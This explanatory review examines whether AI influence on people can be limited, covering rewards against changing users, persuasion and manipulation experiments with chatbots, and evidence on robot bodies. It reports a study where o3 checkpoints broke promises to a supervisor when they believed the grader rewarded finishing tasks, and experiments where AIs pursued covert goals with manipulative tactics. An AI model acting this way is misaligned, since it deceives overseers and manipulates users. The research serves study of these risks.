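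Companies have commercial reasons to prefer long-term rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system now running in several parts of Pinterest that rewards recommendations for what users do later as well as for immediate engagement. One reward is for getting people to use the site for things beyond their established interests. Someone who came for recipes may be glad to discover gardening, but the system is still rewarded for changing what people do. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it reduces performance and they think the current risks are limited. They see it as preparation for much more capable systems.

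### Models that aim at the grader

All of these methods assume that a system's behaviour follows from its score. That is true by definition of the ideal systems in the diagrams, but a trained model may have picked up habits that have little to do with its score, or learned to reason about the score itself. In the second case, which researchers call reward-seeking, the model tries to work out what the grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward, and does that.

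Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader behaves identically to one that wants to do what its developers intended, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To distinguish these motives, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

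They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was honest when it thought the grader wanted honesty, and mostly broke its promise when it thought the grader didn't. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on average across 14 coding tests, though stronger in some than in others. Since o3 is an old model and these versions lacked safety training, the numbers don't describe any product in current use. The trend may matter more than the numbers, because developers have been doing more of this kind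 of training. *Physics of RL*, a blog post based on a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely.

This affects path-specific objectives and MONA in two ways. If more training makes models track their scores more closely, then removing a reward for changing people should have more effect. But a reward-seeking model acts on what it *believes* the grader wants. Developers might hold users' tastes at a default when they calculate the score, while the model, having read about recommender systems, assumes that the grader wants clicks. And once the model is talking to customers with no grader present, its training score no longer gives it any reason to leave their tastes alone.

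## What text conversation alone does to beliefs

Training may fail to stop an AI from trying to influence people, so someone might prefer to close the text channel, as limiting the AI to embodied agents would. How much that would achieve depends on how much text conversation influences people. Several large experiments have measured this, mostly by asking people for their views, letting them chat with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then asking again.

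### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

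- The first group chatted with an AI that had a covert goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- The second group chatted with an AI that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
- The third group talked to no AI and read arguments on a set of cards.

The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows how much more a slanted conversation does than slanted reading material.

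After at least five exchanges, or after the cards, participants gave their position again and made a decision about real money. In the policy experiments they could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group that shared their view. In finance they could stake an extra $1 on the investment they had chosen, which might double it or halve it. In health they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. (The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.)

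The table shows what share of the people who started out opposed to the goal switched sides, and what share of all participants committed money.

| | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
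| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 314 people switched after talking to the AI with only a covert goal and 190 didn't, for odds of 1.65. After the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, for odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI and the cards did equally well. The ratio is 1.83 for policy and 0.79 for health.

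The AI had less effect on what people did with their money. The difference was statistically significant only in finance.

It is unclear why the AI did so badly in health. Participants there found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it less engaging on medical topics. The cards it was compared with were also unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

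Results also differed significantly between countries in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. Indian participants, for instance, were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them became more convinced of their original view. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't isolate the AI's effect in each country.

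### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues had two groups talk to an AI, which let them separate propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how much talking to it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the AI given just a covert goal.

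In the policy experiments, the first AI was barely more persuasive. 49% of people switched sides instead of 46%, which could easily be chance, and the same share donated. If these tactics were what changed people's minds, the difference should have been much larger. Telling the model to manipulate did make it more persuasive about health, where 55% switched instead of 41%, but the researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so we don't know how much more often the model used them.

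Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had maligned a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in more ordinary conversations. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In many conversations the model had a hidden aim, for example to get people to invest more, even in risky products. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation, which produced nine scores, and compared each score with how far people's beliefs had moved. Eight scores had practically no correlation with the change. The ninth,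 a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of 0.14.

Language models that read a whole conversation and then predicted the person's final belief did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But their predictions were still off by about 15 points on average on a 100-point scale. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have given nearly the same average error.

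Tests without real people can give a very different impression. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models talk to simulated users and found a correlation of −0.89 between how manipulative the conversations were and how well the users resisted. GPT-4o played the users and judged both manipulation and resistance, so the result may reflect GPT-4o's assumptions about manipulation more than how people respond to it.

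Banning particular tactics would probably do little to limit how much an AI changes people's minds. The AI with only a covert goal used none of the eight tactics in more than 90% of its responses, yet it got many more people to switch sides on policy than the cards did. A ban might still be worthwhile, because people can reasonably object to an AI that tries to frighten or shame them, whether or not it succeeds.

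### Why facts persuade

The number of factual claims an AI makes explains much more of its effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. On average, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points out of 100 compared with no persuasive conversation, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by about 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

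The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or asking questions and listening. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than having no particular strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average.

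Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments with voters in the US, Canada and Poland in *Nature* the same year. Akbulut and colleagues report that Lin's team also found that AI could persuade people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims made in the conversations. It rated 81% as accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

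The models' false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The study also suggests that restricting a few large developers wouldn't be enough. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added only about 1.6 points of persuasion. Another method needs less computing power and made more difference to small models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and always sent the reply it picked. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, similar to a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Anyone enforcing a ban on text would therefore have to look for small, private systems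 as well as well-known chatbots.

### AI against professional persuaders

Closing the text channel to AI might not change much if people are just as persuasive in text, because campaigns could hire people to write instead. But Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that AI could be more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues describe a trivia experiment with 1,242 people and money at stake, in which beliefs about the right answer moved by 17 percentage points after a conversation with an AI and by 9 after one with a human.

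But most people aren't especially good at persuading strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Both argued for positions on ten British policy issues, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat.

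| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Talented amateurs | The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
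| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

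When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

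This suggests a much milder rule than the embodied restriction, which is to limit how much text an AI can send and how quickly. That could remove its advantage over skilled people while still allowing text conversation. The AI would still be as persuasive as an elite debater, though, and could talk to millions of people at once. A talking robot would already have a similar limit, since reading a 294-word message aloud takes about two minutes.

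In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation therefore has fairly little effect several months later. Someone who talks to an AI every day could hear new arguments before the effect of the old ones wears off, but the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

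### Petitions and donations

Giving people facts is a weaker explanation of how AI gets them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to put their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total, and the conversations averaged seven minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

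Akbulut and colleagues found a gain of only 5 to 7 points in people's willingness to sign a petition. But their comparison group had read one-sided cards, which may have been persuasive too.

The second petition experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions the most but increased signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points. The experiment found no evidence that the models and strategies that changed opinions most also got more signatures.

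One possible reason is that they affected different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An experiment that measures only beliefs would miss much of this second effect, because people can start acting on a cause they already agree with without changing their beliefs.

AI can also persuade people to donate money. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues hired canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, mostly by explaining what a donation would achieve, as instructed. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1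 and the same choice, neither the canvassers' conversations nor the AI's had a detectable effect.

### Rational persuasion in the same channel

Closing the text channel would also stop AIs from giving people good reasons to change their minds. Bengio and colleagues reproduce part of a conversation between GPT-4 and someone who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks on the grounds that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. GPT-4 replied that this was true, but that steel loses about half its strength at 650°C, so a building can collapse without its steel melting. The conversation comes from an experiment with 2,190 participants, in which three exchanges with the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. The effect was still there two months later.

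This is close to an ideal case of rational persuasion, because the person can check the claim about steel and reject it if it is wrong. It's less obvious that making 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is rational persuasion too. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

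If either of the first two explanations is right, people are responding to reasons, at least roughly, but if the third is right, thirty weak claims might work as well as thirty good ones. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that people didn't examine the claims very carefully. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims did as much as true ones to make people feel they had learned a lot. On the other hand, opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

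Whether people would be better informed without these conversations depends on what would replace them. A voter who can't ask a chatbot about immigration may read a campaign leaflet instead, which could easily be more misleading. In the comparison with experts, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and that measures against manipulation are likely to interfere with useful applications such as education. Measures milder than closing the text channel also have drawbacks. Labelling text as AI-generated hasn't been shown to make it less manipulative. Developers could train models to say only true things, but they would have to decide what is true, and the training can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

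A rule that an AI may influence people only through embodied agents avoids these arguments about what counts as manipulation. But if it were applied to text conversation, it would block the explanation about steel as well as the propaganda.

### Outside the experiments

Most of these results come from AIs instructed to persuade people, so they show what a political campaign or an AI with a hidden goal could do through text. They are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that is just trying to be helpful. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini without a covert goal only on simulated participants. In those simulations, it used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of responses when instructed to help someone decide, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal.

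The researchers also paid people to take part, so the AI had several minutes of their attention, which persuaders usually struggle to get. Participants knew they were in a study and had little to lose by changing their answers. They might have been trying to please the researchers, although that would not easily explain effects that last for months.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and people who hear competing views may be less affected by any one of them. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns that used their models found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Of the posts that social media users see flagged as misleading, only about 1% are classified as AI-generated.

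But the experiments could underestimate the influence of text. For ethical reasons, researchers avoid trying to cause serious harm, so they can't test the most worrying cases directly. Their participants also talked to an unfamiliar AI, usually once or a few times, while some people talk to the same companion chatbot every day and become emotionally dependent on it. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent research suggests that people find an AI more persuasive when they have talked to it for longer and in more personal ways.

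## Whether a robot body limits influence

A rule that allowed AIs to influence people only through robots, and not through text, would reduce their influence if robots reached fewer people or if meeting a robot changed people less than a text conversation does. The argument for requiring bodies is mostly about how many people a robot can reach, but nearly all the experiments are about what happens once a robot has reached someone.

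### The case for bodies

A robot can be in only one place at a time. If it holds eight-minute conversations for ten hours a day without a break, it can talk to 75 people a day, or about 27,000 a year. A program that holds a million eight-minute conversations at once, day and night, completes 180 million a day.

A robot also moves and talks at roughly human speed, which gives the person time to think, ask a friend or leave. Bystanders can see and hear it, so if it lies to one customer, others may overhear, whereas a chatbot can tell every user something different without any of them finding out. And a robot is someone's property, so a number plate would let anyone who objects to what it did find out who owns it.

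*Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a post on LessWrong, makes a more general version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The post suggests that developers' efforts to make AI more efficient and less tied to particular hardware may remove natural safety limits. A body restricts an agent's experience to its surroundings and puts a delay between wanting something and doing it. For example, to move a cup, a person needs nerve signals and muscle contractions, and the cup has inertia. The post treats embodiment as a matter of degree, with AI in phones, cars and factory robots more embodied than a model spread across a network with no single point of control.

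The post is openly speculative and offers no evidence. It is also about where an AI runs, while the embodied restriction is only about how the AI's behaviour reaches people. A robot in a shop may get its words from a data centre that also runs ten thousand other robots.

### One model, many bodies

If each robot has 27,000 conversations a year, about 1,800 of them running the same model could talk to 50 million voters within a year. Reaching all of those voters in the last week before an election would take about 95,000 robots. Those are large fleets, but requiring an AI to act through robot bodies would not rule them out.

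Robots that share a plan can also pass people from one to the next. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes how this might work in a school. One robot waits outside a classroom and sends students to a junction, a second robot at the junction sends them down a corridor, and a third at the end points to the exit. No robot has to move far or do anything complicated. The students meet three machines, but a single system has chosen their whole route. The same arrangement that helps in a fire could steer shoppers through a shopping centre.

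People may not realise that the robots are part of the same system. Mizuho, Okafuji and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-agent promotion in a grocery store*, put two robots in a supermarket in Osaka to advertise different products. For some customers, they made the robots as different as possible. One was navy, with a male voice and small, slow gestures. The other was gold, with a black suit, a female voice and large, fast gestures. If two robots like these praised the same product, a customer might easily count that as two opinions. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, note that several experiments have recreated the effects of group pressure with robots, so using more robots could itself be persuasive.

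Requiring each robot to run its own copy of the model, with no network connection, would stop the robots from coordinating or sharing what they learn about people. But identical copies with the same goal would still push everyone in the same direction. A body limits only what one robot can do, so limiting their total influence also requires a limit on the number of robots.

### In the room or on a screen

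The experiments mostly compare a robot that is physically present with the same robot on a screen. In the classic experiment, by Bainbridge and colleagues, participants moved books with the help of a humanoid robot. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily whether it was in the room or on live video, but they were more likely to carry out a strange request when it was in the room. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, give the example of throwing books in the bin. Participants also kept further away from the robot when it was in the room, as they might with a stranger.

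This is a problem for the embodied restriction, because getting people to act against their better judgement is the kind of influence it most needs to prevent. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, whether the screen showed a video of the robot or a virtual character. The survey compared the direction of the results without combining their sizes, so we can't tell from it how much more persuasive the robots were.

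A body also lets an AI influence people in ways a screen can't. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, a robot asked people whether they were interested in a course, and those whose hand it touched while asking showed more interest. Haring and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed a robot's suggestions more often when it used gaze, gestures and closeness than when it used only its voice.

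### The robot in the smoke

In an emergency, people may follow a robot almost without question. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, and did it badly for half of them. It sometimes went into the wrong room and drove in circles, according to *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an account of the study by the researchers' own institution, the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

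Once a participant was behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door to find the robot lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs. Allowing for chance in such a small group, this suggests that at least about 87% of similar people would do the same.

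The researchers ran further tests, bringing the total to 42 people, to find out what would make people stop trusting the robot. For several participants, the robot stopped moving before the emergency, and an experimenter said it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

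The experiment doesn't show that people followed the robot because it had a body, since nobody faced the same smoke with only a voice or a text message to guide them. Earlier work by the same group hints that the body mattered, because people in a virtual building did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. But the virtual building also lacked real smoke. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may have made the difference, perhaps because people under threat are glad to hand over responsibility.

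Other evacuation robots have been much less persuasive. Wagner, who also worked on the smoke experiment, describes another team's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot's guidance. In a virtual experiment by Wagner's own group, a robot that led people all the way to the exit persuaded significantly more of them to follow than robots that passed them from one to the next. So whether people follow a robot depends a lot on the situation and on what the robot does, and the share who followed a physical robot has ranged from about 12% to everyone.

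Researchers want robots like these because people are often slow to leave. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, according to Wagner, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Under the embodied restriction, an AI in charge of a burning building could send a robot into the corridor, but it couldn't change an exit sign or make an announcement over the loudspeakers, although both would reach people sooner.

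### A coach who won't let you stop

Haring and colleagues tested whether people keep working when a robot tells them to. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images and could move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they tried to move on, a coach urged them to keep practising. The wording was based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and ended with "it is absolutely essential that you continue with practice". The fifth time, the session ended, and participants learned that there was no test.

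The first study had 60 participants and three coaches: a human, a small humanoid robot called Nao, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a camera and a new shell. Each coach was either in the room or on live video. The second study used 91 US Air Force cadets, put every coach in the room and added Baxter, a robot about six feet tall. The table shows how many minutes people carried on after first asking to stop.

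| Coach | First study | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter | – | 7.8 |

People obeyed the human two to three times as long as they obeyed the robots, even though the human followed the same script and ignored questions outside it. Among the robots, neither a human shape nor a large body made a significant difference. If a human speaking for an AI counted as an embodied agent, the restriction would still allow the most effective of these bodies.

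Having the coach in the room had a weak effect. People continued for an average of 15.6 minutes with a coach who was present and 11.7 with one on video. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but narrowly reached it when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before asking to stop. The averages include the human coach, so they aren't purely about robots, and each combination of coach and location had only ten people. The number of images people looked at after asking to stop didn't differ significantly.

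The study also had no group without a coach, so some of the roughly ten extra minutes may have come from the experimental setting rather than the robot. Several participants said the coaches' feedback hadn't helped them learn, which may have made the robots less convincing than useful ones would have been.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook and colleagues found no effect of a body in a task where people had more reason to resist. Participants imagined they were operating a drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been an enemy or a civilian, heard the robot's opinion, chose again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

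The robot disagreed with people at random half the time, whether or not they were right. Nobody told them this, although the robot said it could make mistakes. In the first experiment, 66 people had a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with them and 69 saw an animated version projected at the same size. When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% after a disagreement.

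The projection influenced people about as much as the physical robot did, even though they rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent. A physical body was clearly not needed to influence these decisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that having one moderately increases or reduces influence.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, went further by removing most of what made the robot seem human. All three versions were on a screen:

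| Agent | Identifications changed after it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 67.9% |
| Motionless machine that spoke | 68.9% |
| Motionless machine that gave its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% |

The two that spoke during the task had slightly more influence, and the difference was statistically significant. Still, a few words in a text box changed people's minds nearly two-thirds of the time. Closing the text channel would stop that, but these results suggest that the AI would lose no influence if it could give the same verdicts aloud through a robot.

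Holbrook and colleagues say the task wasn't meant to resemble real military procedures. The participants were students in the first experiment and a more varied group in the second, not soldiers.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the tasks differed. People in the drone simulation were unsure what they had seen and wanted a second opinion. Those who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to change their minds, which suggests they treated it as a source of information, and information is the same whether it comes from a body or a screen. When the robot asks people to throw a book in the bin, it gives them no reason to think it's a good idea. They presumably do it because of something like the awkwardness of refusing, and it's more awkward to refuse someone who is standing next to you.

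If that is right, a body adds most to social pressure and least to factual persuasion. This would fit Haring and colleagues' results fairly well, because their coach applied pressure and did slightly better when physically present. AIs persuade people in text mainly by giving them a lot of facts, and a robot can give people the same facts, though more slowly, so restricting an AI to a body would do little to limit this kind of persuasion.

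Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest that people trust an agent when its characteristics seem to suit the job. A machine with a camera seems well suited to classifying images, but they expect that a robot with a face and gestures might have a larger advantage in judging someone's intentions or negotiating.

Human-likeness could also hide the effect of a body. The robot in the drone experiment had an expressive face and varied its phrases, both in the room and in the projection, and Holbrook and colleagues think this may have masked any effect of its physical presence. The second experiment gives this limited support, since a machine that didn't look human had just as much influence if it spoke the same way. A robot's behavior seems to matter more than its appearance. That may be why Haring and colleagues found so little difference between Nao and the Roomba, which had the same voice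 and script.

The setting matters too. Mizuho and colleagues compared their 28-centimetre-tall supermarket robots with videos of them at about the same size. They analysed data from 50 people, who each heard two 40-second advertisements and later wrote down what they remembered. The robots and videos did not differ significantly in how much people remembered or how strongly they felt the robots' presence. The researchers suspect that the music, crowds and colourful packaging masked an advantage that appears in quiet laboratories. Their study was only large enough to detect a big effect, and it measured memory rather than purchases.

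Finally, the size of a robot's effect depends on what the researchers compare it with. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 participants solved puzzles with no advice, random advice, or personalised advice from a voice, a robot on video or a robot in the room. The robot's effect could look larger when compared with no advice than when compared with the voice.

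None of these experiments compares a robot with a text chatbot when both run the same model and try to persuade people of the same thing. That comparison matters most for the embodied restriction. A robot on a screen already has a face and a voice, so finding no difference between it and a robot in the room doesn't show whether either is more persuasive than plain text.

### Robots that run language models

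Most robots in these experiments followed a script, or a person controlled them in secret. Robots that hold open-ended conversations are newer, and there is very limited evidence of how persuasive they are.

Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, connected a humanoid robot called Pepper to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now long out of date. Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each division, Pepper argued for whichever option had received the least, and the participant could change their answer.

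People followed the robot Pepper's suggestions in 22 of 36 cases, or 61%. It did best on food, with 9 out of 12, and worst on charities, with 6 out of 12. One participant followed all three suggestions but said afterwards that the robot wasn't persuasive at all. The requests were modest. On charities, whenever Pepper named an amount to move, it was only 10 francs. Participants' general attitudes to the topics didn't seem to change.

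With so few people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The pilot also had no version without a body, so a chatbot might have done just as well. The robot had problems that a chatbot wouldn't have. It misheard at least part of 39% of people's remarks, paused for about three seconds before answering, and couldn't stop talking when someone interrupted. The researchers have since built a faster system that people can interrupt, so Pepper's slowness in the pilot is a poor guide to how much a body slows an AI down.

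A 2024 study by Kim, Lee and Mutlu found that robots running language models were better at engaging people than agents that used only voice or text. This comes close to comparing their influence, but people can be engaged by a conversation without changing their minds.

Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, propose a general model of how such agents persuade. They treat the body as one of many background factors, along with task difficulty and the presence of other people, and put most of the emphasis on the information the agent has. Their only test so far used a text chatbot and 113 people online. The chatbot was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the subject. A robot could use the same information without violating the fixed-body condition.

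### Bodies that are not there

Augmented-reality glasses add computer-generated objects to the wearer's view of the real world. If the objects stay in place, cast shadows and respond to touch, the wearer's brain can accept them as part of the room. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) says this depends more on consistency than on detail. For example, a virtual table still seems real when it is dimly lit, but not if your leg passes through it.

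Rosenberg imagines someone wearing such glasses in a coffeehouse. While the wearer is looking away, an AI adds a couple at the next table. The couple make small talk until the AI can tell from the wearer's eyes and expression that the wearer is listening, and then they talk about how pleased they are with their new car. If the wearer seems more interested when they mention the engine, they say more about performance, and if the wearer's attention drifts when they mention the sound system, they drop it. A carmaker has paid for this, and the wearer believes the couple are real strangers.

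The couple would break a rule that allowed only physical robots but satisfy one that also allowed on-screen characters, since they have visible human bodies. They would have almost none of the features that make a body seem safe. The same couple could appear in a million coffeehouses at once. Nobody else in the room can see or hear them, so there are no bystanders to witness the conversation, and they have no physical body to carry a number plate. They talk at human speed, but that hardly matters when there can be so many of them.

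Virtual characters could look different to each person. Rosenberg describes a short film in which a family of three wears AI glasses in a restaurant, and each of them sees a different waiter, designed to sell that person more food. Someone might meet dozens of such characters in a week and think of them as separate people, while the company behind them keeps a single record of what works on that person. Robots that share a model could also seem separate while drawing on a single record, but it would be harder for them to change their appearance for each person.

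Rosenberg's examples are predictions, not experiments, so they don't show whether an imaginary couple would sell more cars than a text advertisement. If physical presence makes robots more persuasive because people feel that someone is there, convincing virtual characters might have the same advantage, but they might not if the effect depends on people knowing that the robot could touch them.

Rosenberg proposes that virtual people should look clearly different from real ones, and should say when they are promoting something and who is paying. He also proposes banning AI systems from watching people's reactions and adjusting their persuasion in real time. The ban would apply to a robot with a camera too, which a rule limiting AI to embodied agents would still allow.

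Augmented-reality glasses could also weaken a rule that let AI influence people only through physical robots. Rosenberg warns that the glasses could hide parts of the real world, for example by drawing a construction fence over a homeless encampment. They could cover a robot's number plate or give the robot a human face in the same way. A rule that relies on people noticing robots would therefore also have to regulate what the glasses may hide.

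### How much a body limits influence

None of these experiments found that a robot in the room had significantly less influence than one on a screen. At least one found no detectable effect of physical presence, and at least one found that it made people clearly more willing to do something odd. These results give little reason to expect a body to make an AI less persuasive in each conversation, except by slowing its speech to human speed.

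Requiring a robot body could reduce an AI's influence only by limiting how many conversations it holds, though for now the reduction would be large. Even if robots were twice as persuasive per conversation as text, it would take 1.2 million of them to match the program that holds a million conversations at once. This limit depends on robots being expensive and rare, so it would weaken as they became cheaper. A regulator who wanted the limit to last would have to cap the number of robots. But a regulator could get much the same limit without requiring a body by capping the number of conversations a chatbot may hold, at 75 a day for example.

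### Seeing the robot and finding its owner

A body could still make an AI's influence easier to see, even if it made that influence stronger. The people in the smoke experiment could hardly have missed a brightly lit machine with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, but seeing it didn't stop them from following it. They also couldn't tell who was in charge by looking at it, because the researcher controlling it was out of sight.

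Small robots are also easier to overlook than the argument for bodies assumes. Mizuho and colleagues gave their participants a map showing where the supermarket robots were and told them to stop and listen. Three of the 28 people in the groups with physical robots still didn't stop. Ordinary shoppers without a map would presumably miss the robots more often, though a talking robot at the front door would be harder to ignore.

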